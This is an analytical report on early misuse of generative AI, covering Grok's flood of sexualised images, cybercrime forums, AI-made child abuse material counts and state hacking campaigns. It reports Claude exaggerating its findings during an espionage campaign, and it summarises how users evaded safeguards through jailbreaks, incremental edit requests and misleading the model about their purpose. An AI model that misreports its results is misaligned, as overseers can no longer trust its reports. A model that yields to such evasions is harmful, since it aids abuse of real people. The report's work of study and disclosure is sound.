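The Center's estimate is a simple extrapolation. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualised. If *N* is the number of images Grok posted in the period, about 4.6 million, the estimate is

*N* × 12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 3 million.

With a random sample of this size, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 in either direction, so it can't explain the gap between 1.8 and 3 million. The Center's period was two days longer, but this added only about 200,000 images. Most of the remaining gap comes from what each team counted. The newspaper left out men and children and described its figure as conservative. The Center included anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

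AI Forensics' figures suggest that the newspaper's share is about right for women, although they cover an earlier period and are based on a different definition. Of the people in minimal clothing, 81% appeared to be women, which works out at roughly 43% of all images.

None of these definitions depends on consent, so the totals include adult creators' edits of their own pictures and are not counts of sexual deepfakes. Indicator noted in January that such creators, some of them AI-generated characters, seemed to account for a sizeable part of what was visible.

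The estimate for children is much less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and scaled this up to 23,338. With sampling error alone, the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error. Later accounts sometimes treat this estimate as a count. AI Forensics reported that 2% of its images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure includes clothed children.

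Copyleaks reported about one non-consensual image a minute, while Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the Center's total at 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks based its estimate on a brief look through the media tab, using cautious criteria, on 31 December, when the surge was just beginning. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January. Indicator gives the same number for the whole day, which is probably a mistake. At 6,700 an hour, Grok would have made about 160,000 in a day, close to the newspaper's average of 200,000.

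### Restrictions and investigations

Several governments acted before xAI restricted the tool. Priyanka Chaturvedi, an Indian politician, wrote to India's IT minister, and on 2 January the government gave X 72 hours to take down unlawful content. Malaysia's regulator announced an investigation on 3 January, and Britain's regulator, Ofcom, said on 5 January that it had urgently contacted X. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, found that on 6 January users could still get images with a plain request for a transparent bikini.

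xAI answered Chan's request for comment with an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies". X said through its safety account that it removed illegal content and permanently suspended the accounts responsible. It repeated Musk's warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it.

On 8 January xAI stopped the @Grok account from making sexual deepfakes of identifiable people, and limited image generation through the account to paying subscribers. It told the Commissioner that on 14 January it had extended the block to its other services. The New York Times reported on 22 January that the restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Engadget mentions reports that the app still undressed real people in images. Either the 14 January block was narrower than xAI suggested or it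 didn't work well.

Charging for a tool doesn't stop people from abusing it. The researcher Lefkowitz examined 43 incidents and argued that the paid tier made money from the feature without addressing the risk. ElevenLabs had also restricted voice cloning to paying users in 2023. Payment can deter casual users and make the remaining users easier to identify, but only if the company acts on what it knows about them.

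The restrictions reduced the abuse. On 13 and 14 January, close to 10% of the images AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal clothing, down from 53% around the turn of the year. The total number of images had also fallen sharply. X told the Commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but gave no total, so the number that remained is unknown.

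The Commissioner opened an investigation on 15 January and published the findings on 11 June. The Commissioner found that the companies had broken Canadian privacy law, because nobody had asked the people in the pictures for consent and the safeguards were too weak. The Commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the findings and said suspension wasn't warranted, but accepted the other recommendations, including yearly outside audits.

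The European Union has moved more slowly. The European Commission announced a formal investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), and the investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026) points out that the Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. None of X's three reports assessed Grok, and one called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". An EU ban on nudify tools took effect the same week Vergnolle's article appeared. In it, Vergnolle asks whether enforcing the existing rules vigorously would achieve more than adding new ones.

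Ofcom also opened an inquiry. In October it said that X had become faster at handling reports but that illegal hate and terrorist content was still a concern, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Plaintiffs in court cases over Grok say it made naked images from photos taken of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). In late November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which has owned xAI and X since February. They allege that Grok had weaker safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

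### What continued after the restrictions

The best evidence on what happened next comes from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. In late 2025 they asked X for data under the EU's rules for researchers, and X refused. So from 19 February to 27 March 2026 they used ten of their own accounts to look at Grok's public replies at random times, which probably broke X's rules. They collected about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images in 50,041 of those were still available.

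An open-weight AI model searched the conversations for cases in which a user explicitly asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok produced one. It flagged 2,643 cases. One of the researchers then checked each by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with available images. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding these cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

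The true share could be higher. The team checked the model against human judgement on 200 conversations, but only 100 of these came from the roughly 47,400 that the model had classified as harmless. If it was wrong about one in every hundred of the 47,400, there would be about 470 more cases, and the share would be about 4%. The 1,436 conversations with missing images could also include deepfakes that X or the users had deleted. On the other hand, people can disagree about what counts as intimate, and only one person made the final decisions.

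The 65% and 3% figures can't be compared, because the Center counted every sexualised picture, whether or not anyone had objected to it, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people that Grok had fulfilled. They have no comparable data from before the restrictions, so they can't say how much the restrictions achieved. The study does show that the blocks let through some of the requests they were supposed to stop. Cases appeared throughout the five weeks, usually in a low single-digit percentage of each day's image conversations and once in slightly more than 6%.

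The requests suggest where the blocks were weak. Many users asked for a series of small changes, each of which might look harmless without the picture. About 60% of the confirmed conversations included a request for more revealing clothes, and 42% included one to remove clothing or show more of the body. Only 5.2% involved a change to swimwear. X had specifically promised in January to block bikinis, and The New York Times had already noticed that Grok mostly ignored requests for them but still put women in leotards. The low figure may mean that this block worked and users asked for something else.

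Nearly 86% of the conversations targeted a single person, and about 81% of the targets appeared to be women. The model classed 22.7% of the targets as private individuals, but it assigned people to the right category only 52% of the time, so that figure is very rough. The researchers think it is more likely too low than too high.

A few users committed much of the abuse. The cases came from 839 accounts. The 170 accounts with more than one successful request produced 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active produced 20.3%, or about 34 cases each. xAI could see far more of these users' activity than the researchers could, and closing those nine accounts would have removed a fifth of the abuse in the sample, at least until their owners opened new ones.

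Abuse also continued after the study period. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation still found explicit AI-generated content on Grok in June.

### Was it a failure of detection or of action?

The Grok case has two sets of lags, one for the requests of spring 2025 and one for the wave that December.

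| Episode | First known harmful use | First report | Notice lag | First effective response | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to undress women, spring 2025 | 4 May 2025 | 6 May 2025 | 2 days | 8 January 2026 | 247 days |
| Mass abuse, December 2025 | Between 23 and 28 December | By 28 December | At most 5 days | 8 January 2026 | At least 11 days |

The discovery of an earlier case could lengthen the first notice lag, but only to about five weeks, because the @Grok account couldn't edit pictures before April. The first response lag would shrink to a few days if the refusals that followed 404 Media's story counted as effective, but DUBAWA's findings later in May suggest that they didn't stop the practice.

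These figures suggest that the main problem was the companies' failure to act. Users, journalists and a researcher had described the abuse publicly in May, and at least one victim had complained to X directly. The companies say they knew by 28 December, and the Center's count starts on the 29th. Grok therefore posted all of the estimated three million sexualised images after the companies knew of the problem.

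X had been slow to act on this kind of complaint before. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Qiwei and colleagues reported intimate images to X. X quickly removed the images reported as copyright breaches, but those reported as non-consensual nudity were still online three weeks later.

The companies say they "acted promptly", as X put it in November 2026, once people found ways to misuse Grok Imagine. They told the Commissioner that they had begun a crisis procedure and searches for abusive content on 28 December, and that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. Eleven days is also not unusually slow, since OpenAI took 16 days after Sora 2's launch to pause videos of King. But the requests in May were blunt, and a plain request for a transparent bikini still worked on 6 January, so disguised wording explains only part of the abuse.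 xAI could also have switched off editing while it worked on a solution, just as Microsoft withdrew Tay.

Both companies also argued that the user who types a request is responsible for the picture. In July 2026 xAI sued a user whom it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. Users who make sexual deepfakes are responsible for them, but the Commissioner answered that X and xAI were accountable too, because they had built the tool, ran it and made it available as part of a business.

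The companies may have had a commercial reason to delay restrictions. On 6 January X's head of product said the previous four days had brought the highest engagement in the platform's history, although he didn't mention the images. Before the wave, Musk had complained at a meeting about restrictions on Grok's image tools, according to a CNN report cited by Indicator. Virginia alleges that SpaceX saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in the deepfakes. None of this proves that anyone delayed the restrictions on purpose.

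xAI also failed to plan. It had considered that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it rated the occasional sexual deepfake a "low" risk and didn't consider that large numbers of users might make them. It didn't assess the @Grok account separately, reasoning that the account only gave people another way to reach an existing service. xAI overlooked that the account publishes its pictures to everyone in the thread. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

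Harmful use was hard to detect in Grok's separate app and website, where outsiders can't see what users make. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for child abuse material, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, Indicator reports. When the Commissioner asked how many harmful deepfakes the separate service had produced, xAI said it had no reliable way to tell. The company sends tips about child abuse material to the American clearing house for missing and exploited children, but according to Harrison Dupré, the clearing house said that more than 90% of them lacked the information needed to make them useful.

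## What do criminals and state hackers find first, and who notices?

Anyone reading X could see users ask Grok to undress women, but cybercriminals, state hackers and people who trade child abuse images try to hide, and different observers find each group. Academic researchers can read the more open cybercrime forums, and hotline analysts have legal permission to examine child abuse material. When a state hacker uses a hosted model, the model's developer may be the only outsider who sees the requests.

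### What members of cybercrime forums do with AI

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the broadest study of AI on cybercrime forums. It uses CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of forums and chat channels. The researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" and found 808,526 threads. They kept the 97,895 that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

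Software sorted these threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. None of the 11 had more than 100 threads in any month, though the software left many threads unsorted. Two researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They had chosen 600 at random, in two ways, and a language model had picked the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

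The threads the model picked were longer and more technical than the random ones, and on their own they would have given "a wholly misleading characterisation of activity". The random threads included more common uses of AI that the model had missed. Threat reports can mislead in the same way, because people who look only for AI-assisted hacking will find examples without learning how rare they are.

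Early on, criminals used generative AI mostly in money-making schemes that already relied on automation. In search-engine fraud, operators fill websites with generated text, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from advertisements. Others use AI to make social media bots look more human, or to write messages and produce pictures for romance scams. Many schemes earned only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work.

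AI also hurt some of these businesses. Website operators complained that they were losing visitors to chatbots and Google's AI summaries, and responded by generating even more pages. Some romance scammers thought their potential victims now preferred to talk to a chatbot.

Forum members mostly used the same products as everyone else. Sellers had advertised "dark" models such as WormGPT as free of safeguards and built for crime. Many members asked for free access, but hardly any reported success with these models. The self-described developers of one such service admitted that anyone could get the same results by using a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT. Interest in dark models declined from early 2024, and members turned to jailbreaking mainstream ones. By the end of that year, they were complaining that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues,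 who are otherwise critical of the AI industry, conclude that safeguards hinder novices.

Novices gained little from AI. They could already buy or download ready-made attack scripts, which were easier to use than code that was hard to get from a chatbot and that they couldn't fix. Skilled programmers saved some time on routine work, often in their legitimate jobs. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw.

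In the second quarter of 2023, a forum user advertised fake nudes of "any girl" for a dollar each, made with an AI tool that he said he and three partners had created. The advertisement appeared a few months before the cases in Almendralejo and Westfield but four years after DeepNude, so he was charging for an abuse that other people had invented.

### Why this underground borrows its tools

Hughes and colleagues argue that the advertisement's pattern is typical: cybercriminals adapt other people's inventions and rarely produce their own. New kinds of attack usually come from universities, security companies and government agencies, which have the money, equipment and expertise for research. A criminal who experiments risks arrest and has no investors to absorb the losses if the experiment fails.

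Criminals also have less need for new technology than outsiders might expect. In much of cybercrime, a few people now build a tool and rent it to customers who don't understand how it works. The sellers spend most of their effort on administration, customer support and getting the money out safely. Writing code faster doesn't solve those problems. Criminals are inventive in other ways, particularly in finding business models and hiding automated activity from platforms.

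If this argument is right, ordinary businesses will usually use an AI tool successfully before forum criminals do, and a developer could anticipate some misuse by watching which legitimate uses become cheap and reliable.

The argument's weak point is that it relies partly on what forum members don't discuss. For example, the researchers found almost no discussion of using AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) to help run criminal businesses. They reason that if a method had worked, people would have started selling guides and services. That is plausible for people who make money by selling methods, but a group that profits from keeping a method secret would leave no such trace. The archive also excludes invitation-only forums.

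Even open forums contain groups that are easy to miss. Hassane Amadou, Fouad and Motii (2026), in *Can We Unmask the Underground*, grouped members of three forums from the same archive by what they wrote instead of whom they replied to. They found communities of fewer than 100 people. On one forum, they could identify some groups interested in hacking nearly a year before those groups could be identified from the pattern of replies. The study wasn't about AI misuse, so it doesn't show that anyone was hiding it. But a random sample of a few hundred threads could easily include none from a group that small.

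### Voice cloning and other fraud

The forums contain little evidence about voice-cloning fraud. They had a small but steady number of threads on voice cloning, in which members mostly discussed news reports. One seller of sexual content wrote in early 2025 that he answered customers in a cloned voice and that this helped win their trust. Nobody has verified his account. Hughes and colleagues found no real discussion of successful voice or video fraud against businesses.

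They suspect that more professional groups commit this kind of fraud and don't talk about it on open forums. If so, a victim, a bank or the police would probably notice it first. Someone who searched only the forums could not tell when the fraud began.

Developers can see more of the fraud that involves written messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, very likely based in Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to prepare reports on their victims. Some users identified themselves as scam workers, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Their messages suggested they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Anthropic (2025) also reported a romance scam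 bot that ran on AI models. Romance fraud is therefore one of the few uses that both the developers and the forum researchers found.

The police sometimes warn the public before the developer does. The same OpenAI report describes scammers who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money that people had lost to other fraudsters. The FBI had issued an alert about this scam in August 2025, six months before OpenAI's report, though OpenAI may have noticed and banned the accounts before publishing the report.

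### Have the models of 2026 changed this?

The forum data end in December 2025, and at least two later cases involve more serious hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The criminals planned to use this one against many targets at once.

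Google found the exploit by analysing the attackers' code, not from the logs of its own model, Gemini, which it doesn't think they used. The developer of whichever model they did use may never have noticed. Google told the affected software's maker, which issued a fix. Google Threat Intelligence Group says its discovery may have prevented the attack, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them.

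Google's "high confidence" that AI was involved is based largely on the style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a language model wrote some of the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the program. Google also argues that language models are better than conventional scanners at spotting this kind of flaw, a mistaken assumption in the software's logic, but human experts find such flaws too.

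Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse of Claude since December 2025. It describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work in the operation. In another case, the criminals were stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". CyberScoop highlights another case in the report, in which Chinese undergraduates ran a workshop for developing exploits.

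Together, these cases make it hard to argue that AI has little effect on serious hacking, but it is still plausible that the underground borrows its methods. Data theft and extortion are old crimes, and Anthropic says that criminals have adopted a way of organising AI agents that it first documented in a state-sponsored campaign in November 2025. Methods now spread faster, however, and this one passed from state hackers to criminals in less than a year.

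It is less certain that beginners have benefited. The ShinyHunters affiliates could already build and run large systems for collecting stolen passwords. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they got AI to coordinate the steps of an attack rather than for their technical skill. However, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026), the sample included only accounts with enough detail for a full assessment. That probably left out many people who tried something briefly and gave up.

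The criminals in the September report's cyber cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None of the cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra cyber safeguards. The report therefore shows what older or less capable models can do for a skilled group, but gives little indication of what would happen if criminals had free use of the strongest ones.

### Closed child-abuse forums

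Few outsiders can lawfully look at child abuse material, so hotlines are usually the first to recognise new uses of AI in this area. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, began monitoring AI-generated material in early 2023 and published its first report on it that October. Offenders knew about it earlier, but nobody has established when they made the first such image, so it is unknown how long hotlines took to notice.

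IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a dark-web forum that its analysts examined in December 2025. Members could choose from 202 custom models, some of which produced likenesses of real children, including known abuse victims and child actors.

IWF analysts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know the event never happened. An AI image of an unfamiliar child could therefore pass for a photograph, so the IWF's counts of AI images are probably too low.

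The increase from 2024 to 2025 also varies widely depending on what is counted. The IWF received 491 reports containing realistic AI-made material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). A report can contain many files. Analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI images and videos, up only 14%, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), but the number of AI videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

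If the total of 8,029 includes all the videos, still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600, so the clearest change was a shift to video, not a surge in every kind of AI material. The videos were also unusually severe, with 65% in the worst legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos the IWF saw. AI was still a very small part of the hotline's work, as the 491 AI reports were about one in 600 of the 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds listed in IWF's *Annual Report 2025*.

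### What the American tip line counted

American technology companies must report suspected child abuse material to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* records 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports did not involve people generating images.

| What the AI-related reports of 2025 concerned | Number of reports |
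|---|---|
| Material that Amazon's AI services detected in training data | 1.1 million |
| Material that other companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Users who tried to generate it from an uploaded file and a written request | More than 30,000 |
| Users who applied AI to an abuse file without a written request | More than 145,000 |
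| Other exploitation, such as sexual chats | More than 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | More than 133,000 |

About one report in 200 is a confirmed case of a user generating or possessing AI-made material. The true share is probably higher, because some reports about altered files and unclear uses may also involve such material. Even so, the jump from 67,000 to 1.5 million reports does not measure how fast this abuse grew.

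Amazon's reports concerned suspected abuse images in data it was checking before using it to train models. Such images are evidence of serious crimes, but finding them doesn't show that anyone misused a generative tool. Amazon says in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that it knows of no case in which its models generated such material. The company gave NCMEC almost no information about where the files came from. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tip line, called the volume "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

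Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* says that nearly 80% of the "generative AI" reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated material. For months, news coverage had presented the 485,000 reports from that period as evidence of a flood of AI-generated CSAM, until Bloomberg looked into Amazon's figures. Stanford CIS blames the reporting form, which had a single tick-box for training data, new images and failed attempts.

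The companies also miss AI-made files in the material they report. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies flagged just over 11,000. An analyst at NCMEC is therefore often the first person to recognise that a file is AI-made, even when a company found it.

Children notice some of the abuse themselves. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed somebody had faked, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. They made 397 in all of 2025. Some of these fakes may not have involved AI. In the United States, NCMEC says investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-made abuse material in 2024 and 2025, and that many of the offenders were people in the child's life.

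### State hackers in the developers' logs

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage. It believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The group misled the model about its purpose, but its sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It has not said when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went unnoticed.

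Anthropic published its account in November and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the practical work, while humans chose the targets and approved the main steps. It also admitted that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that the report had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have targeted them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) notes complaints that AI's role was unclear.

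Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but made a similar criticism. She wrote that nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to intervene. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered some of these points in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the company had shared indicators privately with partners. He also said that humans had done the hardest part, building the system that directed Claude, but that the same campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

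The complaint about missing evidence is fair, but the one about ordinary techniques is less persuasive, because Anthropic itself said the group relied mostly on standard tools. Anthropic's main claim was about how much human labour the model had replaced, which only someone with the logs can check.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Her suggestion is speculation, but a group that runs its own model doesn't appear in developers' logs.

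Much of an operation can happen outside those logs, as an OpenAI case shows. OpenAI banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. OpenAI discovered the operation because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models. OpenAI then searched public sources and found online activity consistent with some of the tactics described.

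Another case has better outside support. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking group that spied on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used Claude in nearly every part of its work, including to change its malware whenever security products recognised it. Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods in July. This time, Anthropic also named the malware and published indicators of compromise, the kind of information critics had wanted the year before.

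### What the firms gain from these reports

Developers and security companies have something to sell. Anthropic ended its account of the Chinese campaign by arguing that the abilities the attackers used also made Claude "crucial for cyber defense". On the web page with its report on the zero-day exploit, Google invites readers to request a demonstration of its threat intelligence service. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

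A developer also takes a risk by publishing, because each case shows that somebody got past its safeguards for a while. The developer therefore has a reason to choose cases that ended well. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case it reported, and that the cases "aren't typical misuse". Readers therefore learn about notable attacks the company caught, but not about ordinary misuse or the attacks it missed.

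Firms can also draw different conclusions from what they see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that malicious users were mostly fitting AI into their existing ways of working. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse", because hackers had begun to use malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The two findings are compatible, since a few groups can try something new while most use AI for routine tasks, but someone who read only the first report would get a very different picture of the threat from someone who read only the second.

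A single well-documented case in a developer's logs can be stronger evidence of who came first than thousands of forum posts, because skilled groups don't announce what they are doing. The forum posts are more useful for learning what is common. AI companies and security vendors generally don't release the data behind their reports, so their claims are most credible when somebody else has seen part of the same operation, as the FBI had with the fake lawyers and Microsoft had with the Russian group.

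## Do these groups really come first, or are they only the easiest to see?

Hobbyists, trolls and schoolboys appear early in many of the known abuses of generative AI. They may have moved first, because they had more reason to, or less to lose, than other people. Or others may have moved first unnoticed, and these groups only left the clearest traces. Research on innovation and crime gives reasons to expect that some people lead, but studies of how AI incidents get recorded give reason to doubt that the records show who they are.

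### Why some people would move first

Firms learn little about future needs from their typical customers, as von Hippel argued in *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (1988). People who know a product well find it hard to imagine using it differently. In one experiment he cites, people could solve a problem only by bending a paper clip into a hook. They were much less likely to think of this if they had just seen the clip holding papers together.

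Von Hippel advised firms to study *lead users* instead. A lead user has a need months or years before most of the market does, and stands to gain a lot from meeting it. People who expect a large benefit often build a solution themselves rather than wait for a manufacturer. Von Hippel and Urban (1988) report that users had developed 82% of the commercial scientific instruments examined in earlier research.

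If misuse works the same way, the first people to abuse a new tool should be those who already commit the abuse by slower or cruder means. The Reddit programmer of 2017 fits well, since Reddit already had a forum for putting celebrities' faces on other people's bodies. So do the eating disorder groups that built chatbot "coaches". The paper clip experiment also suggests that a tool's makers might miss such uses because they have spent months thinking about the intended one.

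Lead users are easier to identify afterwards than at the time. Someone with an unusual need is a lead user only if the rest of the market later develops the same need. Von Hippel dealt with this by choosing a trend first. In a trial with circuit-board design software, experts told him and his colleagues that boards were getting denser, so the team surveyed 136 users and looked for those already designing the densest boards. A developer who wanted to find the lead users of a harmful practice would likewise have to guess which practice was about to grow.

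Flowers (2006), in *Harnessing the Hackers*, described *outlaw users*, who oppose or ignore the limits that products, technical standards or laws place on them. A small, skilled elite makes the modifications and a much larger group adopts them. Outlaw users may have the same skills and early needs as lead users. Lead users are usually willing to talk to the manufacturer, but outlaw users often hide from it because their work may break the law or infringe the firm's rights. Flowers took his examples from digital industries and was unsure how far the idea applied elsewhere.

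*Outlaw Community Innovations* (Schulz and Wagner, 2008) tested part of this idea on people who modified Microsoft's Xbox, a games console hackers had cracked by the end of 2001, the year it came out. In spring 2005, Schulz and Wagner posted a questionnaire on two websites for Xbox modifiers and received 2,256 responses. About 20% of the respondents had helped write or modify software, and the rest used what others had made. Most people modified their consoles mainly to get more functions, and secondarily for fun or to play pirated games. Those who wrote the software did it largely for fun and intellectual stimulation.

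The 20% is probably too high for Xbox modifiers as a whole, because people who write software are more likely to visit such websites and answer a long questionnaire. The finding about motives is more useful here, because the person who first gets round a restriction may want only the challenge, while somebody else uses the method to cause harm. The Xbox is an imperfect parallel, though, because piracy costs a company money, whereas a sexual deepfake humiliates a person.

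Criminologists have paid more attention to the product than to its users. At the end of the 1990s, Grundy, Rogerson and Pease described three phases that follow an innovation in *Criminology and the crystal ball*. Its makers neglect the consequences for crime, offenders reap a "crime harvest", and the makers then add protection. One example is a plastic window whose design made burglary easier until manufacturers changed it. They thought these phases applied to "every innovation one can think of", which is too strong. Innovations that led to a wave of crime come to mind more easily than those that didn't.

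Ekblom's *Future Imperfect* gives an example of misuse that needed no technical skill. Within weeks of a borough introducing wheeled bins, burglars were climbing on them to get over garden walls. To foresee such misuse, Ekblom suggests asking whether a change gives offenders new resources, makes the risk and effort seem low, reduces shame, brings targets within reach or discourages people who might intervene. The same questions apply to a boy with a nudify app.

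### Who the theories point to

Together, these theories suggest four conditions that would lead someone to misuse a new tool early. None of the theories lists free time, but it follows from Schulz and Wagner's finding that people write such software for pleasure, since unpaid work takes spare hours.

| Condition | Basis | Who should move early | Case that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong motive | Von Hippel | People who already do similar harm by cruder means | Makers of fake celebrity pornography on Reddit |
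| Free time | Inferred from Schulz and Wagner | Hobbyists | Jailbreakers who refine one prompt for months |
| Low cost of being caught | Flowers, Ekblom | Anonymous users, or people who expect a mild penalty | 4chan users with cloned celebrity voices |
| Access to targets | Ekblom | Classmates, colleagues and online followers | Pupils with classmates' Instagram photos |

The theories disagree about how much skill the first misuser needs. According to Flowers, a skilled elite comes first and everyone else follows, while Ekblom's theory is that anyone can be first if the product is easy to use and a target is at hand. Sexual deepfakes have fit both theories, at different times. Face-swapping required programming in 2017, and a programmer was the first to misuse it. By May 2025, Grok would undress a woman in a photograph on request, and the earliest known cases came from ordinary users of X.

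This may also explain why pupils appear in the record so much later than hobbyists. Schoolboys had free time and access to targets in 2017, and many probably expected little punishment, but few could have written the software themselves, which was necessary until ready-made nudify tools existed.

Professional criminals have the strongest financial motive, but they also risk arrest and lose money on failed experiments, so the theories don't clearly predict whether criminals come early or late. Almost every group meets at least two of the four conditions, so it is easy to explain afterwards why any of them came first. The theories make it plausible that hobbyists, trolls and pupils come first, but don't show that they do.

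Flowers's account gives a reason to distrust the record. If the people who lead also try to stay anonymous, the earliest misusers should be hard to find, and the people outsiders notice may be later adopters. Trolls are an exception because they want strangers to react.

### How a case gets into the records

A harmful use enters a public incident database only after four steps. Someone has to recognise the harm, then tell a journalist, a court or another public body. A news outlet or official source has to publish something about it, and the database's editors or software have to find what was published. If each step succeeds a third of the time, only one case in 81 gets into the database.

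The main databases carry out the last step differently. Editors choose the entries in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a third catalogue that groups news reports about AI incidents and hazards. This catalogue covers more but needs more cleaning. When Allmendinger and colleagues combined the three, they first had to check whether each OECD entry described actual harm. After removing duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came from the OECD alone.

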